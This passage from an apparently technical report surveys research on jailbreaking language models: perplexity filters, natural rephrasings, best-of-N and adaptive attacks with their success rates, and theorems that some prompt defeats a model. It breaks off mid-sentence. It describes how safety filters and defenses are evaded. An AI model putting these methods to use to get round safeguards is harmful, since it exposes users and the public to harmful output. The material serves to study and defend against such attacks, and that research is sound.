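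Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran the published search on an open model and used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the resulting 1,407 prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200, excluding those in which the search had not changed its starting text. But some of the 175,000 ordinary prompts they collected had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these ordinary prompts were very short, and others contained program code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

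Prompts with suffixes are long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. On test data it caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks. It missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks, because their perplexity was similar to that of normal text.

Jain and colleagues tested a simpler filter, which blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds the highest value found among plain harmful requests. At most 1% of the suffix attacks got through, but the filter also blocked an average of 6.3% of harmless instructions across five models. If a million prompts included a thousand suffix attacks, it would block nearly all the attacks and about 63,000 harmless prompts.

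An average over the whole prompt can also hide a short strange passage. For example, 20 tokens at 10 nats each and 180 tokens at 3 nats each average 3.7 nats, a perplexity of only 40. The team therefore also tried a windowed filter, which checks ten tokens at a time. It caught every suffix attack but blocked 8.9% of harmless instructions.

When the search also minimized perplexity, the new suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The suffixes were also hardly more effective than the bare request. In 2023 this looked like good news for defenders, because optimizers could not yet find strings that were both fluent and effective.

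*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that fluent suffixes from later optimizers can match the whole-prompt perplexity of normal text. Windowed perplexity may still spike, but a single spike does not identify an attack, so the paper's detector looks for a sustained rise. All these filters check whether a prompt is probable enough under a stand-in for D. A fluent suffix can pass that check even though an attacker chose it by studying the model.

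### Fluent rephrasings

An attacker can also rephrase a request in ordinary words, without optimization. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, compared the probability of such rephrasings with that of other attacks. For each prompt, they found the least likely stretch of five words according to Google's Gemma 2 9B.

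| Kind of prompt | Log-probability of the least likely five words | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original harmful request | −48 | 86 |
| Natural rephrasing | −55 | 101 |
| Prompt refined by an attacking language model | −58 | 502 |
| Optimized suffix (the method of Zou and colleagues) | −145 | 193 |
| Template with a suffix found by random search | −368 | 2,182 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the least likely stretch of a typical rephrasing is about 600 times less probable than that of the original request, and for an optimized suffix the factor is about 10⁴². A filter strict enough to stop the rephrasings would also stop a lot of normal text.

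To test whether the rephrasings work, Addepalli and colleagues started with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories of misuse. For each request, language models wrote about 1,000 different questions on the same subject. The instructions to these models did not mention evading safeguards, and nobody used the target models' replies to improve the questions. For comparison, the team generated about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each request. They sent both sets to the target models with randomness switched off, and another model judged the replies.

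| Target | Original requests that succeed | Requests with at least 1 successful rephrasing | With at least 10 | With at least 100 | Average successes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% | 68% | 8% | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 91% | 50% | 2% | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 89% | 68% | 13% | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 99% | 89% | 53% | 123 |

Plain paraphrases did less well against GPT-4o, with at least one success for 67% of requests and an average of 22 per 1,000.

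GPT-4o resisted 96.4% of the natural rephrasings, and a certificate for that distribution could have shown this. But for 89 of the 100 requests, an attacker targeting that request could still have found a question that worked.

The model was also much weaker on some subjects than on others. If every rephrasing had succeeded with the same probability of 3.6%, the chance of 1,000 attempts without a success would be about 10⁻¹⁶, but 11 of the 100 requests had no successes.

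The judge's mistakes make the 89% less reliable than the 68%. On a set of examples that people had labelled, the judge labelled 10.5% of the safe ones unsafe, and with 1,000 attempts even a far lower error rate would produce a false success somewhere. But it seldom mistook plain refusals for successes. When the team sent each original request to GPT-4o 100 times with some randomness, they recorded a success for only 3 of the 100 requests. They also ran a stricter test on the older GPT-4, counting a rephrasing only if it succeeded in at least three of four attempts. By that standard, 82% of the requests had a successful rephrasing, compared with 41% for paraphrases.

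These questions are close to blind draws until an attacker tries them and keeps one that works, which breaks the blind-draw assumption. They differ somewhat from the prompts used in safety training, which affects how often they succeed. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen had trained on the original requests, which would explain why all three refused those requests. Against GPT-3.5, rephrasings closer in meaning to the original succeeded less often, although the success rate was still near 80% at a similarity of 0.7, where 1 means identical. In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk on the same work, Addepalli (2025) concluded that "safety training does generalize partly, but not completely."

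Defenses that rely on attacks looking strange do little against the natural rephrasings. Three such defenses, tested on GPT-3.5, delete words not found in a dictionary, substitute synonyms, or make random changes to the prompt. They cut the success rate of optimized suffixes from 47% to between 0 and 15%, but that of the natural rephrasings only from 95% to between 82 and 88%.

### Repeated tries

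Suppose that each try succeeds independently with probability r. The chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − r)^N.

With r = 10⁻⁴ and N = 10⁴ it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Thirty thousand tries bring it to 95%.

The clean test on 10,000 prompts in the last section still allowed a failure rate of 0.03%. At that rate, an attacker who draws 10,000 new prompts from D has a 95% chance of succeeding. The attacker breaks an assumption only by selecting the successful prompt, and a later section bounds how far such selection can move the distribution.

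The tries must differ. If the prompt is fixed and the model always gives the same reply, N tries are no better than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) identifies two sources of variation: random changes to the prompt and randomness in the model or its defenses. It recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by N, which was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how often repeated attempts succeed when both the prompt and the model's reply vary randomly. They made random surface changes to 159 harmful requests, sent up to 10,000 versions of each, and checked the apparent successes by hand. On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one unaltered try succeeded for 0.6% of the requests, compared with 41% for 100 altered versions and 78% for 10,000. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate rose from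 0 to 50%. A successful prompt produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when sent again, so the attacker was selecting for chance variation in the replies as well as for prompts the model handles badly.

### How success grows with the number of tries

If every request had the same r, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries would shrink exponentially. At r = 1% it would be 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues found much slower growth, which roughly followed a power law:

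−log(success rate) ≈ a · N^(−b).

When the success rate is close to 1, the left-hand side roughly equals the unbroken share, so that share falls by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in N.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive this pattern from differences between requests. After N tries, most requests with r well above 1/N have fallen, and most of those with r well below 1/N have survived. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with r below 1/N. If the share with a rate below r is proportional to r^α for small r, the unbroken share is proportional to N^(−α). The paper assumes that r follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, which has this property. Its formula for extrapolating from n tries to N is

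unbroken share after N ≈ (unbroken share after n) · (n/N)^α.

For example, if α = 0.4 and half the requests still fail after 100 tries, 20% would still fail after 1,000 tries and 8% after 10,000. Feng and colleagues estimated α from 100 tries per request and predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

A test with a single try can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random surface changes did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but better by the fifteenth. The fitted α is specific to the set of requests, the attack, the target and the judge, and according to the paper, a different set of requests may change the whole extrapolation.

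Two papers from 2026 disagree about what happens beyond the range that researchers can measure. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, separate two regimes. If some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, the unbroken share falls polynomially, as N^(−ν) for some positive ν. An optimized addition to the prompt may raise the rate for every request, so that even the safest one gives way with at least some fixed probability per try. The unbroken share then behaves like

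C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN),

where e^(−μ) is the highest probability with which any request survives a single try. If that probability is 99%, no request has more than a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 tries. In their experiments the small model Llama 3.2 3B moved towards this exponential regime under attack, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the polynomial one. The theorem depends on an assumption about the very safest requests, which are the hardest to measure because they almost never fail.

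Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both laws. In his model, the logarithm of r roughly follows a bell curve across requests, so extremely small rates are rarer than under a Beta distribution. The local exponent of the unbroken share therefore keeps growing with N instead of staying fixed. With his fitted values for Qwen 2.5 7B, his formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 near 100 tries and 1.5 near 10,000. A tenfold increase in tries would leave about a third of the remaining requests unbroken with the first exponent and about 3% with the second.

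He also argues that the exponential regime may be an artefact of finite benchmarks. In a set of 400 requests, one is the hardest, and once N is large enough that only this request remains, the curve becomes exponential whatever the wider population looks like.

Some earlier evidence supports a drifting exponent. Hughes and colleagues noticed that the curve for GPT-4o bent below their power law. Their forecasts from 1,000 tries to 10,000 were off by an average of 4.4 points for text and were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable. Biroli fitted his model to at most 100 prompt variations and extrapolated successfully to 10,000, but only for open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly with random noise added inside the model, not to the text. If he is right, a developer who extends a straight power law from a small test will underestimate the risk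 from a persistent attacker.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

A service that answers millions of people runs a similar experiment without any single attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how bad the worst prompt will be among n prompts in use, given a test on far fewer. They define p(x) as the probability that the model's reply to prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than one reply per prompt, since a prompt that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have a p(x) of one in a million. If the service gives one reply to each of n prompts, the chance of at least one failure is

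1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)),

and the largest values of p(x) often account for most of it.

Extreme-value theory describes the largest values in big samples and allows only a few shapes for their distribution. Jones and colleagues transform p into the score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls along a straight line. Let Q(n) be the level that a fraction 1/n of prompts exceeds. The straight line implies that

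−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−c)

for two constants, which they estimate from the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose that Q is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 100,000 at n = 1,000. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 5/6, and applying the same factor again gives about one in 15,000 at n = 10,000 and one in 3,000 at n = 100,000.

They tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base versions of both. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the largest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

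These forecasts are useful, but they extrapolate from a straight line through ten points and do not give a bound. They also rely on the same-distribution assumption and on simulated attackers who do not adapt to the model.

### Attackers who learn from the replies

An adaptive attacker uses earlier replies to choose each prompt, so the success rate can rise from one try to the next. If the rate starts at 10⁻⁴ and doubles with every reply, the fourteenth try has an 82% chance of success. An attacker whose rate stays at 10⁻⁴ needs about 17,000 independent tries for the same chance of at least one success. Real attackers do not improve this regularly, but the example shows why a failure rate measured on a fixed set of attacks does not bound an adaptive attacker's success rate.

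*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed this by retesting 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads for a user). Most of the defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The retests used several kinds of search, each of which proposed prompts, scored the results and used the scores to propose better prompts. Attack success rates were then above 90% for most of the defenses.

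The defenses worked in different ways. Two that add protective text to the prompt had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive search got past them more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate filters that screen for attacks, three let through more than 90% and the most resistant let through 71%. A defense that relied on a hidden check failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew its design, so secrecy helped only a little.

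A low figure such as a 1% success rate can be accurate for the attacks in a benchmark but, like the Egida certificates, it does not cover attacks devised later. Nasr and colleagues write that, because adversarial tasks are open-ended, "real attacks will inevitably be out of distribution".

The team showed that the defenses can be broken, but did not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. For each defense, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. They grant that filters still stop unsophisticated attackers. But their automated searches were not the strongest attacks available. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people broke every defense they tried. In the subset of scenarios where the team compared the two directly, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded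 in all of them.

The target models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are poor estimates for the strongest models of late 2026. The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is still a concern for newer evaluations. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads each reply and changes its approach over several rounds, while the defending model treats every round as a new conversation. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0 and 1%, so a test limited to that turn could hardly have distinguished these defenders from perfect ones.

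## Proofs that some prompt will defeat the model

Nasr and colleagues' adaptive searches got past particular defenses, but experiments cannot settle whether someone could build a model that no prompt defeats. Four papers offer proofs that some prompts must get through. The proofs are fairly short, and their implications for real models depend mostly on their assumptions.

### Good and bad text in one model

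Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a well-behaved source P₊ and a badly behaved source P₋. The model gives a sequence of sentences s the probability

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s),

where α, the weight of the bad source, is small after safety training. The formula describes someone who picks a source once, at random, and lets it write the whole text. A reader who has seen the beginning can work out which source is probably writing, and the mixture's predictions follow the same arithmetic. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad source after a prompt s are

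odds after s = α / (1 − α) · P₋(s) / P₊(s).

If the prompt is much more typical of the bad source than of the good one, the odds shift toward the bad source, and the model continues mostly as that source would.

How fast they rise depends on a number β. Wolf and colleagues assume that on text from the bad source, the good source pays on average more than β nats of extra log loss per sentence, however long the text already is. After k sentences, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) is then more than βk on average. At least one sequence of k sentences must reach the average, so there is a prompt that multiplies the odds by at least e^(βk). The two sources become equally likely when e^(βk) is about 1/α, which gives

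k ≈ ln(1/α) / β.

If α is one in a billion and β is 5 nats per sentence, then ln(1/α) is 20.7, and the sources become equally likely after about four sentences.

| Sentences in the prompt | Probability of the bad source, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001% |
| 2 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 98.6% |

The full theorem concerns behaviour. Every sentence gets a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and the bad source must have an average score of at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. For any tolerance t, there is then a prompt of

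(1/β) · [ ln(1/α) + ln(1/t) + ln 4 ]

sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + t. In the example, with t at 0.01, that comes to six sentences. If further safety training made the bad source another billion times rarer, the attacker would need ten.

The paper extends the result to three common precautions, with some extra assumptions for the first two. If a system prompt encourages good behaviour, the attacker needs a longer prompt, and the extra length is proportional to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. If the developer generates n replies and shows only the best, the attacker needs another ln(n)/β sentences, which is fewer than two for 1,000 replies in the example.

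### Whether a trained model is such a mixture

In one sense every model of web text is a mixture, because different people wrote the text and one can sort them into two groups and add up their contributions. The theorem also requires that the bad source stay bad whatever text comes before, and that its weight be above zero.

These conditions already imply most of the conclusion. By the first formula, P(s) is at least α · P₋(s), so on text from the bad source, the model's total log loss exceeds that source's by at most ln(1/α), however long the text is. A model that still predicted an apology after page upon page of vile text would exceed this bound, so it cannot be a mixture of this kind.

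For example, a model might occasionally write a bad sentence but always apologize after two in a row. This model gives bad behaviour a positive probability, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no component that stays bad after every prompt. Such a component would sometimes write three bad sentences in a row, which the model never does. Safety training can push a model in this direction, since developers can train it to refuse after the kind of text that would convince a Bayesian reader that a bad component is writing.

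Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model with safety training. Nobody can extract the true components of a model, so they fine-tuned copies to make disagreeable statements and used these as stand-ins for P₋. In one experiment, they fed the original model text from such a copy and measured the KL divergence between the two models. The divergence fell over the first three sentences, and a fitted line gave ln(1/α)/β = 3. The original model's replies also turned disagreeable after about three sentences, and a standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their experiments, ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β was between 5 and 20.

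In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues estimated β using the original model as P₊. They tested it on text from a different disagreeable copy, whose training statements they had formatted differently so that the original model would keep resisting. The original model's extra loss was at least 20 nats per sentence and did not fall as the text grew longer. If the original model were a mixture that included this copy, with ln(1/α) no higher than 30, its total extra loss could not exceed 30 nats, but it passed that limit by the second sentence. By this test, the original model behaved like a mixture that contained the earlier disagreeable copy but not this one.

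The theorem needs only one bad source, so this is still bad news for Llama 2. But it does suggest that being a mixture is a property to test for, one bad source at a time, and that a developer may be able to train it away. To further support the assumption, the paper reports that a simple classifier could use the model's internal representations to separate desirable from undesirable statements with about 95% accuracy. This is weak evidence, because a model can recognize bad text without being likely to continue it.

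The paper also compares the chat model with its pretrained version, whose β was about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. These effects could cancel out, since under the formula for k the attacker's prompt would stay the same length if training doubled both ln(1/α) and β.

### One request, many phrasings

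In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide every prompt into a concept, the information wanted, and a query, the way of asking for it. In a request for a cake recipe, the recipe is the concept and "Tell me how to" is part of the query. An attacker keeps the harmful concept and changes the query. They assume that the concept alone determines which replies are possible, and that the query affects only how likely each reply is.

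Their first theorem concerns pretraining. It uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let TV(x) be the total variation between the model's replies to prompt x and the true replies, and let m be the share of D with a harmful concept (the paper writes α). With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training prompts,

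average of TV(x) over harmful prompts ≤ (1/m) · [ training average of TV + √( (KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ) ],

where π is a distribution over models before training and ρ the one after it. This is an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound followed by the division by m from earlier in this report.

A tight bound is bad for safety here, because a model that imitates harmful text well produces harmful text. Suppose the bracket comes to 0.01 and harmful prompts make up 3% of D. Then the average total variation on those prompts is at most 0.33. If 90% of the true replies to them are harmful, at least 57% of the model's replies are harmful on average. If harmful prompts make up only 0.1% of D, the right-hand side is 10, which is vacuous because total variation never exceeds 1. Su and colleagues call their bound non-vacuous because they estimate the square-root term to be below 1, but that estimate is before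 dividing by the harmful prompts' share of D. The training average of total variation is also unknown in practice, because it depends on the true probabilities of replies.

The second theorem concerns models after safety training. Suppose a model has n possible replies for a given harmful concept, some harmful and some safe. The probabilities of these replies add up to one, so together they define a point in a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. The point lies in the harmful zone if the harmful replies have a total probability of at least some threshold p. An attacker who moves the point into this zone needs about 1/p tries to obtain a harmful reply. Changing the query can move the point up to a distance d.

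Let V be the fraction of the simplex that is safe and also out of the attacker's reach. Training draws a model at random from some distribution, and C is the highest density of that distribution in the unreachable region, relative to an even spread over the simplex. The chance that the attacker succeeds is then at least

1 − C · V.

The paper bounds V using the tail of a bell curve, 1 − Φ(a + d · √(n − 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a grows with the number of harmful replies.

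V can be very small. With 1,000 possible replies, half of them harmful, and a threshold of 10%, fewer than one in 10²²⁰ points in the simplex are safe, even if the attacker cannot move at all. A random point spreads its probability over all the replies, so close to half of it falls on the harmful ones.

A trained model is nothing like a random point. Safety training aims to put nearly all the probability on a few refusals, and so to place the model in the tiny region that V measures. If it succeeded for every model, C · V would be at least 1 and the lower bound on the attacker's chances would be zero or less. The theorem therefore shows that jailbreaks are likely if training does not concentrate models deep inside the safe zone, but it gives no reason to think that training can't do so. The proof also assumes the attacker's reach d and does not argue that rephrasing moves the model very far,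 though the rephrasing experiments by Addepalli and colleagues support that claim for the models of 2024.

Su and colleagues put more weight on another assumption, that safety training leaves harmful replies in the support, the set of replies with a probability above zero. They have a good reason for it. Training with rewards usually includes a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best distribution under this objective is

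p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · exp( reward(x, y) / λ ),

and it gives a positive probability to every reply that had one before. But being in the support means very little. If harmful and safe replies were equally likely at first and differ in reward by 20λ, the harmful ones end up with a probability of two in a billion. They are still in the support, and they still count fully towards the number of harmful replies in the theorem.

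The paper's practical proposal follows from the same formula. For harmful prompts only, the penalty compares the new model with the old model's replies to a safer version of the prompt. Averaged over 11 kinds of attack on the HarmBench benchmark, this lowered the attacks' success rate from 42% to 37%. On a second benchmark, it lowered the rate from 28% to 21% but also slightly reduced a score for general helpfulness.

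### Every output has an input

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) assume almost nothing about training. They ask whether a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has an input that produces it.

Modern transformers consist of blocks that add a correction to their input. Before computing the correction, the block passes the input through layer normalization, which rescales it to a standard size:

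g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Here x is a vector (a list of numbers), LN is the normalization, and f is any continuous function, such as an attention layer. Because LN(x) has a limited size, the correction never exceeds some length M, however large x is.

In one dimension, g reaches every target y. At x = y − M, g(x) is at most y because the correction is at most M in size. At x = y + M, g(x) is at least y for the same reason. Since g is continuous, it must equal y somewhere from x = y − M to x = y + M.

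In higher dimensions, the same result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Let F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). F(x) has length at most M plus the length of y, so F maps a large enough ball into itself. Some point x therefore satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)), which rearranges to g(x) = y. If every block can produce every output, so can a stack of blocks, and hence the whole transformer.

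No choice of training data or rewards can remove surjectivity, because the proof works for any continuous f. The proof does require the normalization and addition around f. Jiang and Haghtalab show that without them, ordinary attention layers and simple two-layer networks are often not surjective.

Surjectivity is also stronger than giving every token a positive probability. A transformer gives token i a probability proportional to exp(b · hᵢ), where b is the transformer's last vector and hᵢ is the vector that represents token i. If hᵢ has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector, then setting b to a large multiple of hᵢ makes token i almost certain, and surjectivity means that some input produces that b.

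That input, however, is a sequence of arbitrary vectors. Someone typing a prompt can supply only the vectors that represent tokens, perhaps 100,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The theorem guarantees a solution somewhere in that space, but there is no reason to expect it to be one of those points. The theorem also matches one input vector to each output vector, whereas a chatbot takes a prompt and generates a reply by feeding its own output back in.

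Jiang and Haghtalab prove the opposite result for that second arrangement. If a transformer's output vector becomes its next input, the following output can differ from it by no more than a fixed distance, because every block adds only a limited correction. No input can produce two successive outputs that are further apart, so the two-step process is never surjective. This doesn't prove safety for text either, because a chatbot feeds back the vector of the chosen token rather than the raw output vector, and the unreachable pairs need not correspond to anything harmful. Both theorems leave open whether some typed prompt produces a given harmful reply.

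Jiang and Haghtalab also searched for inputs that would make GPT-2 produce chosen outputs. They adjusted one input vector at a time by gradient descent until the output matched the target. This worked for all 45 targets, which were 20 sentences from newspaper articles published in 2025, years after GPT-2's training, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. It took about ten seconds per token. The search can therefore be fast, at least for a small, old model, when the attacker can use continuous inputs and has access to the weights. The theorem doesn't provide a search method for typed prompts or an upper bound on the computation needed. Jiang and Haghtalab doubt that computational hardness would protect anyone, since an attacker needs to succeed only on some harmful outputs and jailbreaks are common in practice.

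According to the paper, an attacker may need to force only the first few words of a compliant reply, after which the model supplies the rest. Forcing the model to reproduce a whole text would be fairly pointless, because the attacker must already have that text. The danger is more direct for robots, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would do damage. The paper proves a similar theorem for a common type of robot controller, whose inputs are sensor readings.

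### Rewriting prompts before the model reads them

A developer who cannot make the model itself safe for every prompt might add a program that rewrites dangerous prompts into harmless ones before they reach it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what such programs can do, and the proof checker Lean has verified the theorems.

Let f(x) measure how harmful the model's response to prompt x is, and call a prompt safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. A defense D turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x). A developer would like it to have three properties:

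- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt, so the model only ever receives safe ones.

The theorem states that no defense has all three properties if f is continuous, the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece), and some prompts are safe and others unsafe.

For example, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The defense D leaves 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged because they are all safe. These numbers approach 0.5, and a continuous D must send 0.5 to the limit of their rewrites, which is also 0.5. The prompt 0.5 therefore reaches the model unchanged, with a score exactly at the threshold. In a general space, the set of unchanged prompts contains its own boundary, but the safe set does not. Since D leaves every safe prompt unchanged,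 it must also leave some prompts on the boundary of the safe set unchanged.

If we drop any one of the conditions, the difficulty disappears. A discontinuous defense can leave everything below 0.5 alone and send everything else to 0. A defense that does not preserve utility can replace every prompt with the same harmless one. If prompts are isolated points, even a continuous defense can treat the safe and unsafe ones differently.

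The last exception is the most damaging, because typed prompts are isolated points. No prompt lies halfway between two that differ in one letter. Bhatt and colleagues respond that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores, and that the theorem holds for any such surface. This is true, but the boundary point the theorem guarantees may lie between real prompts, where nobody can type it.

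Even a real prompt at the boundary may be harmless, because its score is exactly τ and the developer may have set τ cautiously. To prove that truly unsafe prompts get past the defense, the paper also requires the harm score to rise so steeply beyond the boundary that a defense with limited sensitivity to its input cannot bring it back down. This condition never holds if the score changes equally fast in every direction.

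In the paper's own test, the team measured harm scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid of prompt styles and found 66 unsafe cells. They then built a smooth defense that moved prompts almost sideways and hardly towards safety. The theorem predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and those three and 65 others were unsafe under this defense. The theorem does not restrict defenses that can jump across the grid, because they are discontinuous. A defense with jumps of up to eight steps left no unsafe cells.

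Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't assume continuity and so applies to text. If a defense leaves safe prompts unchanged and never gives two different prompts the same rewrite, its rewrite of every unsafe prompt is also unsafe. Suppose the defense rewrites an unsafe prompt u as a safe prompt v. It leaves v unchanged because v is safe, so u and v have the same rewrite, which contradicts the assumption that different prompts get different rewrites.

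A complete defense therefore has to merge some prompts and lose information about what the user typed. The paper describes this merging as the mechanism by which such a defense works, and it is hard to see it as a failure. A program that replaces every dangerous request with an instruction to decline politely merges all of them, and this is what its developer wants. Anyone who needs the original for an investigation can store a copy first. The real difficulty is to recognize the dangerous prompts, and the theorem takes that ability for granted. (Cryptographic results, covered later, do limit what a fast filter can recognize.)

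### What remains possible

The existence theorems make it unreasonable to promise a zero failure rate over all prompts for a system that meets their assumptions. Ordinary sampling already rules out a rate of exactly zero, since a harmful reply of 100 tokens might still have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ after the most innocent question. A risk that small doesn't matter in practice. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues rules out the more useful guarantee of a small failure rate after every prompt, but only for models that really are mixtures with a persistently bad component.

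None of the four papers proves how much work an attacker must do to find a typed prompt that succeeds. Wolf and colleagues come closest, since they show that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad source would work. But an attacker needs the bad source or a good imitation to draw them, and Wolf and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a model whose weights they had. If only one prompt in 10⁴⁰ worked and an attacker could do no better than guess, a billion tries per second for a century would succeed with probability about 3 × 10⁻²². The existence theorem would still hold, even though the model would be very safe in practice. The experiments in the last section showed that real attackers do far better than guess, but those results concern current models and search methods, and no theorem here implies them.

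These results also largely leave out systems that can refuse to answer. A program that refuses every prompt never gives a harmful reply. Su and colleagues exclude such a program by assuming that the model still gives meaningful replies, and Bhatt and colleagues exclude it by requiring that safe prompts pass through unchanged. There may be systems that refuse only a tolerable share of ordinary prompts and have a provably low failure rate on the rest.

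The theorems also do not cover limits that a separate program places on the replies. In the mixture argument, the prompt changes the model's own probabilities. If a program then checks or caps them, the whole system is no longer a mixture. Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover output filters, and Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as evidence that safety training is not enough without further defenses.

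Finally, a prompt that defeats the model may be extremely rare under D. In the example where α is one in a billion, prompts from the bad source make up only about a billionth of the text the mixture generates. If D resembles that text, an attacker who sends only these prompts makes them about a billion times more common than they are under D. An attacker who could make them at most a thousand times more common would send them at most about one time in a million.

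## Guarantees that limit how far the attacker can move

A low average failure rate under D still protects against an attacker who can make each prompt only so many times more common than it is under D. Write A for the distribution of the attacker's prompts. The density ratio of a prompt x is A(x)/D(x), and C is the largest density ratio of any prompt. Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on x, and let r be the average of f over D. The attacker's success rate is then

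Σ A(x) · f(x) ≤ Σ C · D(x) · f(x) = C · r.

If r is one in a million and C is 1,000, at most one in a thousand of the attacker's prompts succeeds. The same step works for any nonnegative loss, so the average KL divergence on the attacker's prompts is at most C · ε. The earlier division by m is the special case C = 1/m, where the attacker samples from D only within a class of total probability m, making each prompt in the class 1/m times as common.

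The inequality holds for every A with the same cap, so the attacker may study the trained model before choosing A. The cap therefore replaces both the assumption that prompts are drawn without knowledge of the model and the assumption that they come from the same distribution as the training data.

Suppose an attacker draws N prompts from D, tries them all and submits the worst. The attacker can submit a prompt x only if it is among the N draws, which has probability at most N · D(x). So C is at most N, whatever rule the attacker uses to choose. With r = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 draws, the bound on the attacker's chance of success is 10%, and the exact chance is 9.5%. With 10,000 draws, the bound is 100%, which is vacuous.

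The starting distribution does not have to be D. Addepalli and colleagues generated natural rephrasings, 3.6% of which worked on GPT-4o. For an attacker who keeps the best of N such rephrasings, the bound therefore exceeds 100% at N = 28.

Conversely, anyone who can draw enough prompts from D can imitate any attacker whose density ratio is capped at C. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) describes the classical procedure, which accepts each draw x with probability A(x) / (C · D(x)). An accepted draw has exactly the distribution A. Each draw has a 1/C chance of acceptance, so the chance that all n draws fail is at most e^(−n/C). For C = 1,000, about 4,600 draws give a 99% chance of at least one acceptance. A cap on the density ratio is therefore nearly the same restriction as a limit on the number of random tries.

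### Capping the average instead of the maximum

A weaker restriction limits the KL divergence of A from D, which is the average of ln(A(x)/D(x)) over the attacker's own prompts. Sort all exchanges into failures and non-failures. Merging outcomes in this way never increases KL divergence, so if b is the attacker's success rate,

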